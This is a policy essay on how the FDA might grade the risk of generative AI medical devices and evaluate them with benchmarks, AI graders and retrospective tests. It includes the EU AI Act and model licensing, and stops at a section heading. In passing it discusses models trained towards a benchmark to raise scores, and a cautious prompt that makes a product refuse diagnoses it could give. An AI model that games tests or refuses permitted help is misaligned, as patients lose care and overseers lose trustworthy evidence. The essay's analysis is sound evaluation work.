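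That would deal with a problem specific to general chatbots, whose function changes with each question. But if a regulator placed every chatbot at the riskiest point its conversations realistically reach, all general chatbots would fall near the top of the grid, much as a product whose maker listed every disease would fall in IMDRF's highest category. A developer could move its chatbot down only by reliably keeping conversations from reaching that point, for instance by passing anyone who mentions chest pain to a nurse.

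Risk also depends on who uses the tool. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether patient-facing functions carry more risk, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. The agency raises a similar question about generalists using a tool in place of specialists. Measurements and laboratory tests might also move up the consequences axis, since a user often has no independent way to verify a number. That is a slightly odd place for the adjustment, because a user's ability to check a glucose reading affects the chance of catching an error in time, but not the damage done by an error that goes uncaught.

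The FDA treats errors in both directions as harmful for tools that tell people when to seek care. Suppose 1,000 people ask about chest pain and 50 of them need emergency care. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital misses nobody, but 950 people make an unnecessary trip. Another sends 145 people, including 45 of the 50 emergencies, so it misses five emergencies but causes only 100 unnecessary trips. The FDA lists unnecessary care, strain on resources, anxiety and lost trust among the harms of sending too many people. Making the software as cautious as possible therefore doesn't solve the problem, but the grid doesn't specify how many unnecessary trips are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency.

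### One model in four roles

The grid is easier to judge with a single model in view. Imagine that a group of clinics uses one general model, with identical weights, in four roles:

- *Visit notes.* The model listens to a consultation and drafts the record. The doctor corrects and signs it.
- *Chest pain.* A patient at home describes chest pain and asks whether it needs emergency care. The model answers the patient directly.
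- *Insulin.* The model works out each change to a patient's long-acting insulin. A clinician approves the change before it takes effect.
- *Renewals.* The model decides whether to renew a repeat prescription and sends it to the pharmacy. Nobody reviews the decision first.

The table below places these roles on the grid the FDA described. The FDA gave chest pain and insulin advice as examples of high-risk information, but the placements in the table are inferences, not agency decisions.

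| Role | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong output | What would change the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | Possibly off the grid, as a documentation tool | Usually limited, sometimes severe | Adding a suggested diagnosis or treatment |
| Chest pain | Action-directing information | Severe | Passing every such question to a nurse |
| Insulin | Supervised action | Severe | Letting changes take effect before the clinician looks |
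| Renewals | Autonomous action | Limited to severe, depending on the drug | Restricting the list of drugs |

The notes may not be covered by the grid because clinical documentation can fall outside the device definition, according to Hall Render. Errors in them can still cause harm. If the model leaves out a penicillin allergy and a tired doctor signs the note, the next doctor may rely on it. Crowell & Moring advises companies to reassess documentation tools that also generate clinical content. This is sensible because a scribe that adds "consider starting a statin" now has a second role, suggesting treatment.

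The risk of the prescription renewal role depends heavily on which drugs the clinics include. Wrongly renewing an antihistamine will rarely hurt anyone, but wrongly renewing a blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail could cause a serious bleed. The clinics could move this role well down the grid by shortening the list of drugs, without changing the model.

Chest pain and renewals are harder to compare. Renewals rank higher on independence, and chest pain may rank higher on harm. The FDA says that risk rises as a function moves up both axes, but this doesn't settle how to rank two functions when each is higher on a different axis. IMDRF solved this by assigning a category to every cell of its table. The FDA has not done so, and anyone building evidence tiers on its grid would have to assign those categories themselves.

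The grid also leaves out how often the model is wrong. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) likens the two axes to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a function becomes more independent, fewer people can catch a mistake, so a mistake is more likely to do harm. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the model makes mistakes, and a model that misjudges one renewal in ten would have the same place on the grid as a model that misjudges one in 10,000. This is reasonable if the grid is used only to decide how much proof to ask for, because the proof should then reveal the error rate. A position on the grid does not measure how dangerous a particular product is.

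### Objections to the grid

The most practical objection, from Covington, is that the FDA does not say how much testing or monitoring it would expect in each region of the grid, or how the regions relate to Classes I, II and III. The FDA suggests only that evidence could grow with risk. The developer of the chest-pain tool would know that it needs strong evidence, but not whether that means a few hundred graded answers or a trial with thousands of patients. The FDA also does not say which generative AI functions are devices. A general chatbot might give the same chest-pain advice and never be placed on the grid, because its developer never offered it for medical use.

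The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but argues that they should stay separate from device classes. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, wants the FDA to use the axes to decide what evidence a product needs, but not to assign its class or its route to market, which depend on the statute and on whether a predicate exists.

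This seems right as a matter of law, but the grid could still affect what evidence is required, because the FDA can require clinical data within the 510(k) route, as it does for autonomous eye tests. The UpDoc clearance is a reason to want the agency to do so. The FDA's examples put insulin advice high on the grid, yet the agency had cleared the UpDoc product without clinical testing, eight months before the paper appeared.

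The Chamber's complaint about unclear boundaries is also strong. It agrees that a disclaimer should not make an answer count as less directive, but argues that developers need criteria for what counts as directive, with worked examples from different fields of medicine. Without them, similar products may be classified differently, and FDA reviewers will have no common standard.

Supervision has the same problem. With UpDoc, the clinician sets the plan and its limits in advance, and the software gives the patient each instruction. One could call this supervised action, because a clinician chose the rules, or action-directing information, because the patient injects the dose. A sceptic might call it close to autonomous, because no clinician is watching when the software gives an instruction.

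Unclear boundaries cause more trouble when a small step across one brings a much larger burden. The Chamber warns that companies may then design around the categories instead of the actual risk. In the insulin role, a company whose software changes doses on its own could add an "approve" button, describe the result as supervised, and let a nurse clear 80 changes in ten minutes. The risk would hardly change. This problem arises when a company can cross a boundary by changing a label or a button. If the clinics drop blood thinners from the renewals list to reach a lower tier, however, the rule has worked as intended, because the role now carries less risk.

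The Chamber wants objective criteria and no abrupt lines, but it is hard to have both, because a criterion precise enough for two reviewers to apply the same way usually draws a line somewhere. One way to make the steps less abrupt would be to tie each requirement to the fact that makes it necessary. A company that sells to patients would test whether patients understand the output. A company that relies on a clinician's approval would measure how many planted errors clinicians catch, and at what speed. Adding an approve button would then require a test of its own, so it would no longer be an easy way to move down the grid.

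Lenz thinks the FDA should have started with requirements. Developers normally decide what a device must do, derive pass marks from that, and then test. The paper discusses tests and pass marks but does not explain how to write requirements for software whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. For the chest-pain tool, for example, no one can say whether missing five emergencies in 50 is acceptable without first deciding what the tool is for and working out what would happen to those patients without it.

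#### Patients and clinicians

Business groups and patient advocates disagree about patient-facing tools. The Chamber asks the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier simply because the user is a patient. It contrasts a tool that collects points for a patient's next appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The grid already captures this difference, since the second tool is more directive and no clinician stands between its output and the patient. The FDA's concern is stronger in the harder case, where a patient and a doctor receive the same output. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises that concern as limited expertise making errors harder to recognise. A patient will sometimes do better than a doctor, for example in noticing that the software has recorded the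 wrong dose of a drug they take every day. That is a reason to test with patients before deciding, but it doesn't justify assuming that they need no extra protection.

In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, Ruttenberg (2026) objects that the FDA's paper never mentions neurodivergent users. The FDA does propose to test how well products work for different groups, including people with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy, which partly addresses the objection. But a tool that passes on average could still give worse advice to someone who describes pain in an unusual way, or who takes "you may wish to seek care" literally as an option. A developer is unlikely to look for this unless the test plan requires it.

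*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The grid sharpens this dispute because it moves a product to a lower position when a clinician supervises it. The maker benefits from the clinician's attention, while the clinician may get only more things to approve. It seems fair that a maker who relies on supervision should have to show that it works. But the clinic can't hand over all of the responsibility, because it still controls staffing and workload, which determine how long a nurse has to check each dose.

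People disagree more deeply about autonomous roles. At its 2026 annual meeting, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. On that view, no amount of evidence would justify the renewals role. By contrast, the FDA's grid implies that autonomy requires more evidence, but that enough could be found. The case for the AMA's position rests mainly on accountability and on a doctor's ability to notice what nobody thought to ask about. The case against it is that patients are also harmed when they run out of blood pressure tablets because no appointment was free. A study could measure whether doctors' reviews of routine renewals catch enough errors to justify the delay. The disagreement is partly about values, but the grid helps identify the factual part.

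### Licensing a model like a doctor

The FDA's competency approach would adapt the way doctors are trained and overseen to device law. Lenz describes this medical model as a sequence of training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. The FDA does not propose to license software, but if doctors are the right comparison, a regulator could go further and license a clinical AI model as a practitioner. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites three articles in support of its approach: Patel and Blumenthal (2026) in JAMA Health Forum, a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) in JAMA, and Freyer and colleagues (2025) in Nature Medicine.

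One large advantage of a real licence is that the law could require it based on what a chatbot does, whatever its developer claims. American states generally define the practice of medicine by acts such as diagnosing and prescribing, and someone without a licence can't make a diagnosis lawful by calling it information. A similar law for chatbots could cover the chest-pain answer, which the FDA's grid may never cover. Legislators would still have to decide where general information ends and practice begins, which is difficult for the FDA too because the two lie on a continuum.

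The comparison with doctors is weaker for exams. A medical exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know, which works because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can manage a complicated case of heart failure can almost certainly read a drug chart. A model may do very well on one test and fail badly on another that looks easier to a human, so an examiner can infer less from a pass about the untested parts of the job. The Chamber objects to the word "competency" for a related reason, arguing that it suggests a general, human-like ability. It wants companies to test particular tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to call for help, and report where the system is unreliable.

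Licensing a model also differs from licensing a doctor in scale and discipline. A doctor's bad habit harms that doctor's own patients, but a fault in a model can repeat in every clinic that uses it, and an update can change every copy overnight. A board can penalise a doctor through suspension because the doctor could lose a livelihood. Suspending a model is a real penalty only if it falls on the company that sells the model, and the licence then begins to look like a product authorisation.

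Some doctors oppose the idea outright. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March would have the association draft model legislation against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care. It would also bar the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

A licence is an imprecise way to set tiers by role. An American state licence lets a doctor practise in any specialty. The hospital then decides which procedures that doctor may perform there, through a separate process called privileging. Something closer to privileging would suit the four roles better. The clinics might let the model draft notes this year and propose insulin changes next year, but never let it renew blood thinners. The FDA's approach, which gives each function of a configured product a position on the grid, resembles privileging more than licensing.

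### High-risk uses and general models in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for their uses. Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation and supply information to companies that build on the model. The FDA has suggested a voluntary version of this through its master files. Under the Act, developers of the most capable models have further duties concerning severe risks. The Act's duties for developers apply whether or not anyone uses the model in a clinic.

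The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers, of which the high-risk tier matters most here. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an independent assessor to check, such as a medical device above the lowest class. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list in the Act, which includes employment decisions, exam scoring and the triage of emergency patients. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. High-risk systems need risk management, good data, logs, human oversight and suitable accuracy.

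The Act classifies the four roles roughly as one would hope. Drafting notes is not on its list of high-risk uses and would normally stay out of the high-risk tier. Insulin adjustment would be high-risk as a medical device, and renewals probably would be too, if the software decides whether treatment should continue. Chest-pain advice could qualify as a device and perhaps also as emergency triage. But the Act mostly sorts uses into high-risk or not, so its requirements change more abruptly between tiers than anything in the FDA's paper. It also leaves device law to specify how much clinical evidence a high-risk system needs.

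The Act has a useful rule that makes whoever gives an AI system a new high-risk role responsible for it. If a hospital gives a high-risk purpose to a general chatbot that was not high-risk, the hospital takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market. The rule does not help the patient at home, because the Act does not count someone who uses AI for personal purposes as a deployer, and a system's purpose still depends on what its provider says in instructions, advertising and technical documents.

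Duties for general models have applied since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Its December 2025 proposal on medical devices would go further, applying the high-risk duties to devices only through later device rules. That proposal would also loosen Rule 11. If chest-pain software dropped from class IIa to class I as a result, it would no longer need a notified body and so would also leave the AI Act's high-risk tier, unless it counted as emergency triage.

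## What does a benchmark score establish?

Under the approach the FDA described in August 2026, a company would benchmark its product before anyone tried it on real cases. Developers already publish benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant does about as well as the company's frontier models "on an aggregate of health evaluations". That result depends on thousands of smaller decisions about which questions to ask, what a good answer contains and who decides whether a reply is good enough.

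### How a conversation becomes a score

OpenAI's HealthBench tests open-ended answers to health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese benchmark and compares the two, describes how OpenAI built it. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by AI models and then filtered for quality. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. An AI grader, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides which criteria each answer meets. An answer gains points for what it should contain and loses them for what it should not. Its score is the share of the available points it earns, and the model's score is the average over all conversations.

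Suppose the criteria for a chest-pain conversation offer 40 points, 10 of them for telling the patient to seek emergency care. An answer that omits this advice but earns every other point scores 75%. *ClinConsensus* calls this compensatory scoring, because strong parts of an answer make up for weak ones, and uses thresholds instead. The PhysicianBench benchmark, in which models work inside a simulated patient record, is stricter. According to *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026), a project that audits and reruns medical benchmarks, PhysicianBench has 670 checkpoints across 100 cases, and a model gets credit for a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it.

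The choice of items and criteria can change a score even more than the way the score is calculated. OpenAI reported that its older model o3 scored 59.8 on the full HealthBench set, 31.6 on the hard conversations and 92.8 on the version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated. A company could truthfully advertise that model as scoring over 90% by reporting only the last result.

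OpenAI's newer HealthBench Professional has 525 cases in which a clinician asks a professional question and the model writes the next reply. About a third of the cases come from physicians who deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models, and the benchmark over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The scoring adjusts for length because a long answer can influence an automated grader. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8.

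In autumn 2026, the InclusionMed team ran newer models on HealthBench Professional eight times per case, which gave 4,200 grades for each model. The table shows four of the ten highest-ranked models across the project's five benchmarks, with the median for all ten.

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decision-making | Medical calculation | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 56.3 | 62.5 |
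| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 48.4 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| Median of ten | 69.1 | 55.5 | 47.0 | 48.8 |

GPT-6 Astra also had the highest score in all six named specialties, from 56.5 in paediatrics to 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology. A score of 56.5 means the average answer earned a little over half the points the physicians had made available, on questions OpenAI chose partly because they were hard. It does not measure the percentage of patients the model would treat safely.

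### From "scored 90%" to "safe in this role"

A clinic that takes a high score as proof of safety is assuming that the test items resemble its own work, that the model was not trained on them, and that the scoring gives enough weight to harm. It is also assuming that it will use the same configuration as the testers and that its users will behave as the test's designers expected. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to doubt each assumption, though the evidence against some is much stronger than the evidence against others.

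**Do the items resemble the role?** InclusionMed combines four public benchmarks, chosen from 388 candidates, with a private one of its own. None of the five is mainly about helping patients, so the chest-pain tool in the earlier example of four roles for one model has no close match here. A good score on clinicians' questions would be indirect evidence at best. Of the 1,034 tasks, 338 had an identifiable country, and 318 of those were set in the United States. Rankings also vary with the kind of work. GPT-6 Luna came eighth of 22 models in reasoning but twentieth in tasks that required it to carry out actions. A clinic choosing a model for prescription renewals would need the result for actions, because that role involves sending something to a pharmacy.

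**Had the model seen the test?** Developers train general models on vast amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Because of this contamination, a high score may reflect memory. The FDA lists contamination as a problem with public benchmarks, along with saturation and unrepresentative items. Little direct evidence shows how much it inflates medical scores. *InclusionMed* describes checking each benchmark for documented safeguards and evidence of exposure, but gives no estimate of the effect on scores. Keeping a test private does not rule out contamination. The project's private diagnostic benchmark adapts 312 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published, so a model could have read the originals.

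A developer can also train a model towards a test without any test items entering the training data. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) warns of this "train-to-the-test overfitting", in which a model improves on one test set at the expense of other tasks. *Cura 1T* (2026), on the development of a health model, shows why developers might train this way. The base model lost most of its HealthBench points by leaving out things the rubrics required, so the developers trained it on examples that corrected such omissions. Its score on HealthBench Professional eventually rose from 0.503 to 0.662. More complete answers may well be better for patients, but a gain on the test that guided the training is weak evidence that the model has improved elsewhere.

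A benchmark is saturated when most models score near the top, so that it no longer separates them. The InclusionMed team dropped three medical knowledge tests for this reason, and the original HealthBench because it barely distinguished eight current models. Saturation is a serious fault in a test meant to rank models, but less serious in one meant to set a minimum. Most people pass a driving test after enough lessons, and the test still keeps some bad drivers off the road. Models are also far from the ceiling on some medical work. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a benchmark of long, fragmented medical records, the top listed model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a pass rate of 43.9%.

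An average score can rise while some answers become much worse. One training round in *Cura 1T* raised the model's average from 0.503 to 0.601 on HealthBench Professional and from 0.222 to 0.332 on the hard set. But among the conversations that got worse, scores fell by an average of 0.252 and 0.508 respectively. Some conversations will get worse by chance in any round, so averaging only those exaggerates the problem. The developers still considered the losses serious enough to undo the round.

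Rare errors are even harder to detect. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one conversation in 1,000, a test with 525 similar conversations has about a 59% chance of containing no such mistake. If one appears, it lowers the average score by less than 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. HealthBench Professional is more likely to catch these mistakes because it includes hard cases, but for the same reason its error rate doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

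Combining several benchmarks adds another layer of averaging. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* weights each capability by how often it appears in healthcare work, and gives 10% to avoiding made-up answers. Frequency is a sensible guide to general usefulness, but a capability that clinicians rarely need may be the one that prevents a death. The same problem affects older statistical tools. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested risk models on seven sets of patient records. On a large set of hospital records for people with diabetes, the model's results stayed stable when the data coding changed, but its ability to rank patients by risk differed between subgroups by 0.262, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

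**Will the clinic use the product that was tested?** GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's workspace for health professionals. That difference of about 11 points is more than twice the gap between GPT-5.4 alone and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital that connected GPT-5.4 alone to its own software because of the higher score would be relying on a result for a different product.

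Even the instructions can change the result. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) gave four models 300 questions each under two prompts. Many of the questions lacked details that a doctor would need. One prompt asked for an accurate and safe answer. The other told the model to list the evidence it had and the evidence it lacked, and to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it did not have enough. An AI grader's measured rate of unsafe overconfidence, meaning a firm diagnosis or plan that the information did not support, fell from 49.3% with the first prompt to 24.7% with the second. The share of answers that asked for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8%.

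The safer prompt also lowered the share of correct diagnoses on cases with complete information and a known diagnosis, from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5's share barely fell, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell by 58 percentage points. A company that reported only the overconfidence score could present the new prompt as a large gain in safety, even if its product now refused to diagnose patients it could have helped.

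**Will users behave as the test assumes?** A benchmark usually supplies a clear question with all the relevant facts. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a randomised trial in which people used language models to work out what condition they might have. Given doctors' complete descriptions, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. When the same models received users' own wording in a single message, accuracy fell 12 points to 83%. It fell to 64% when the exchange took several turns, and only 34% of users ended up with the right answer. They warn that the size of each drop depends on the order of the analysis and that the figures may not apply elsewhere.

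### The FDA's ten elements

The FDA's discussion paper addresses many of these weaknesses by dividing benchmarking into ten elements. The table restates Innolitics's account of them in plainer words.

| Group | Element | What the test would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How quickly the product tells someone to get help, and whether it sends too many or too few people |
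| Safety | Staying within scope | Whether manipulation or a long conversation draws it outside its purpose, and whether it refuses too much |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Whether it sounds sure when the evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and accuracy | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Whether it asks the right questions before settling on a diagnosis |
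| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording and encouragement of overreliance |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, changes in the order of facts and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
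| Agentic conduct | Acting with tools | Safe planning, noticing tool errors and getting human approval before an irreversible step |

The FDA doesn't expect every product to face every test. According to Crowell & Moring, the choice would depend on the intended use and the level of risk. The chest-pain tool would need the tests for emergencies, information gathering, robustness and performance across groups, but probably not the agentic tests, which cover acting with tools. The insulin tool would need the tests for calculation, the skill with the lowest median in the InclusionMed results. The renewals tool would need the agentic tests too. On PhysicianBench, steps that required a model to carry out an action had the highest median failure rate, 17.4%.

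Separate elements make it harder to hide a bad result behind a good one. Under the FDA's scheme, the cautious prompt in Afrasyab's study should do better on handling uncertainty and worse on accuracy, and a reviewer would see both. This works only if the product has to pass each element. Averaging the ten results would bring back compensatory scoring, and the FDA has not said how to combine the results.

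Covington notes that the maker of the device would have to run these tests even when another company supplies the model, because the FDA wants evidence on the finished product and not the model alone. The tests would burden a small firm, but the 11-point difference between two versions of GPT-5.4 is a good argument for requiring them. The model's own scores would still help a firm choose which model to build on.

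The FDA has not set pass marks. It suggests comparing a product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). This bar may already be low on HealthBench Professional, where physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, below GPT-5.4 with no special workspace. The model may have given better answers, but the scoring could also explain the gap. Physicians wrote the rubrics, and a rubric that lists everything a good answer might include can favour a thorough writer over a doctor who answers in three sentences. If so, beating the doctors' score would not show that the model makes fewer dangerous mistakes. A fairer comparison would count the serious errors made by each.

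### Who grades the answers?

The InclusionMed team ran 22 models through HealthBench Professional, which produced more than 92,000 answers, far too many for physicians to grade. Most benchmarks of this kind therefore rely on another AI model to grade the answers. The FDA suggests that graders, whether human or AI, should be independent of both the company selling the product and the developer of the model. Innolitics, which sells grading systems for this purpose, takes this to mean that the agency would accept AI graders if they were independent and qualified.

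On a plain reading, HealthBench's original arrangement would not meet that standard for a product built on an OpenAI model, because OpenAI developed the test, the model and the grader. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* makes a similar point about HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI built and then used to test its own models. Outsiders cannot easily rule out bias in the scores, although these arrangements do not show that the scores are biased.

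Changing the grader can move a score more than changing the model. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports the scores that a Google grader gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published figures on the full HealthBench and 11.6 points higher on the hard set, but 6.4 points lower on the criteria that physicians had validated. Because the differences went in both directions, no fixed correction would make the two graders' scores comparable. A regulator would have to name the grader and its version as part of the test.

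An automated grader's agreement with clinicians matters more than its agreement with other AI models. In Afrasyab's study, three physicians reviewed fewer than 300 answers without knowing which model had written them or how the grader had labelled them. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, flagged every answer that the physicians considered unsafe, a sensitivity of 1.00. Its specificity was 0.55, so it also flagged 45% of the answers they considered safe. If 100 of 1,000 answers were unsafe, a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag all 100 plus 405 of the safe ones, giving a measured unsafe rate of about 50% instead of 10%.

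With Claude Sonnet 5 as a second grader, the cautious prompt still helped, but the measured reduction was 13.1 percentage points instead of 24.7. Both results supported the same choice of prompt, but a hospital could not use either figure to estimate how often to expect an unsafe answer. An independent grader would not have solved this by itself, because a grader from an unrelated company can still misjudge what physicians consider dangerous.

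Before using a grader, a developer can check how well it agrees with physicians. HealthBench includes 29,511 judgements on whether an answer meets a criterion, each labelled by two to five physicians, and anyone proposing a new grader can compare its judgements with theirs. For a high-risk role, a regulator could also ask for physicians' labels on a sample of the product's own answers, with extra cases of serious error, since a grader that handles routine answers well may still miss those errors.

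### The case for a shared examination

Despite their faults, benchmarks are cheaper than trials and make some kinds of testing easier. InclusionMed estimates that 1,000 task runs across its five benchmarks would cost about $64 with GPT-5.6 Luna and about $4,120 with Claude Fable 5.1, not counting graders and other charges. A developer can test hundreds of rare or dangerous situations without putting a patient at risk, and can run the same items on two products or repeat them after an update. Tests that involve a conversation are harder to repeat. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* points out that a new model may reply differently, which changes what the user says next, so a company may need new data after a major update.

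Benchmarks are also more useful for ruling a product out than for approving it. If a chest-pain tool tells clearly described heart attack patients to wait until morning, a clinic doesn't need a trial to reject it. Passing the same test shows much less, because real patients may describe their symptoms badly. Even a failure is convincing only if the grader is right. Physicians would have to review the answers flagged by the grader in Afrasyab's study before anyone used them to reject a product.

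A company can currently pick the tests on which its product looks best, and it has many to choose from. Of the 388 candidate tests the InclusionMed team collected, only 104 came with enough material for others to reproduce them directly. The FDA is considering shared benchmarks, which would let its reviewers compare scores across companies. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the agency has asked whether qualified third parties could keep test sets secret from developers, run some of the tests and provide expert graders.

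A secret shared exam would make contamination less likely and prevent a company from choosing only favourable questions. Developers could still train towards the exam once they learned what kinds of answers score well, so the organisers would have to replace questions regularly. They would also need new clinical cases rather than adaptations of published ones, which a model may have read. A single exam could not cover every role. A common core for emergencies, uncertainty and robustness, with separate exams for jobs such as insulin dosing, seems more useful than one overall score. The FDA also contemplates tests that companies design themselves, so it would have to make the common core compulsory to prevent selective reporting.

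Critics argue that even better benchmarks would leave a gap between scores and performance in practice. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from medicine, education, software and law in which AI systems disappointed in practice. One was a conventional prediction model, widely used in hospitals, that did well in its developer's own validation but then missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. The cases show that the gap can be large, but because the researchers were looking for failures, the collection can't show how often a good score correctly predicts good performance.

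The breakdown by Raman and colleagues is more useful because it separates the part of the drop that a better test could capture from the part it couldn't. Accuracy fell by 61 points, from 95% on the benchmark to 34% among users. A benchmark with patients' own wording and several turns of conversation would have captured 31 of those points. Its score of 64% would have been much less misleading, though still almost twice what users achieved. The other 30 points depended on what people did with the model's answers, which a test of the answers alone can't measure.

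The team proposes that every benchmark come with a "BenchmarkCard", a short document stating who wrote the items, whether the items contain all the relevant facts, how many turns they allow and who makes the final decision. A clinic would then mark which of these conditions hold in its own setting. For the chest-pain tool, the clinic might find that most of them match but that nobody has tested whether patients mention the symptom that matters, or go to hospital when the tool tells them to.

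## What do past cases and simulated patients add?

The FDA suggests following benchmark tests with "clinical confirmation", which means testing the product under real or clinically representative conditions, as Applied Clinical Trials explains. Innolitics lists the five forms it could take, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. *Retrospective evaluation* runs the product on real inputs from past patients. Invented data can fill gaps where records are thin.
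2. *Shadow deployment* runs it on live cases and keeps its outputs out of care.
3. *Standardised patient interactions* have trained actors use it while playing patients.
4. *Clinician adjudication* has clinicians judge real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from the software.
5. *A prospective study* follows real users or patients, and may randomise them.

Not every product would need a prospective study. The FDA hasn't settled how large any of these studies should be, and it has asked the public how to set sample sizes. When a product is tested on old records or trained actors, nobody gets hurt if it gives terrible advice. The same is true of recruiting ordinary people to act out an illness and of having other software play the patient, two methods missing from Innolitics's list.

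### Running the product on old records

In a retrospective evaluation, testers run one fixed version of the product on past cases, give it only the information that clinicians had at the time, and compare its output with a specialist's reading or the final diagnosis.

For the insulin tool, the clinics could give the model six months of glucose readings and compare its proposed doses with the clinicians'. The record would show how a patient fared on the proposed dose only if the clinician had chosen the same one. If the model proposed a higher dose, the clinics couldn't tell whether the patient would have done better or collapsed, because the patient never took it. Yet the clinics most need to learn about the cases where the model and the clinician disagree.

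Emergency department records of chest pain leave out the people who stayed at home. They also contain a clinician's version of the patient's story. A patient who said "I came over funny on the stairs" may appear in the notes as having chest pressure on exertion. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's raw account and a written-up case the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic outpatient study in which the diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients. A model that starts from the finished notes therefore skips much of the diagnostic work.

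Tests on past cases lose less information when the cases are images, because the software gets the same photograph as the specialist. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) tested four commercial general models on IDx-DR's task of finding more than mild retinopathy in retinal photographs, using the public Messidor-2 dataset. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with an estimated 0.94 for retina specialists. With the cut-off set to catch most of the disease, GPT-4o found 88% of the cases and correctly cleared 63% of the patients without it. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the model would miss 12 of them and refer 333 others unnecessarily.

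An autonomous eye test normally has to show at least 80% on both measures, allowing for statistical uncertainty, against a stricter reference based on patients' prognosis. Hunt and colleagues estimate that their easier reference overstates performance by 10–30%. The models may also have seen the public images in training, and nobody tested them in a clinic where staff with little experience take the photographs. All of these flaws make the models look better, so their failure is more convincing than a pass would have been. But the models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

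Hunt and colleagues also propose a way to regulate a general model that does better. State medical boards could license it to assist with one task, much as physician assistants work under a licence. The licence would cover a "bundle" of the model and its fixed prompts, inputs, outputs and thresholds. Unlike a human licence, it would require proof of accuracy on that task. They point out that ophthalmologists find only 30–40% of cases when judged against the strictest reference, and would fail the FDA's test for a device.

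They themselves raise the good objection that software held only to the standard of an average clinician may give patients cheaper care without better results. Requiring proof on the task itself at least avoids the main weakness of licensing a model as if it were a doctor.

### Trained actors and Google's AMIE

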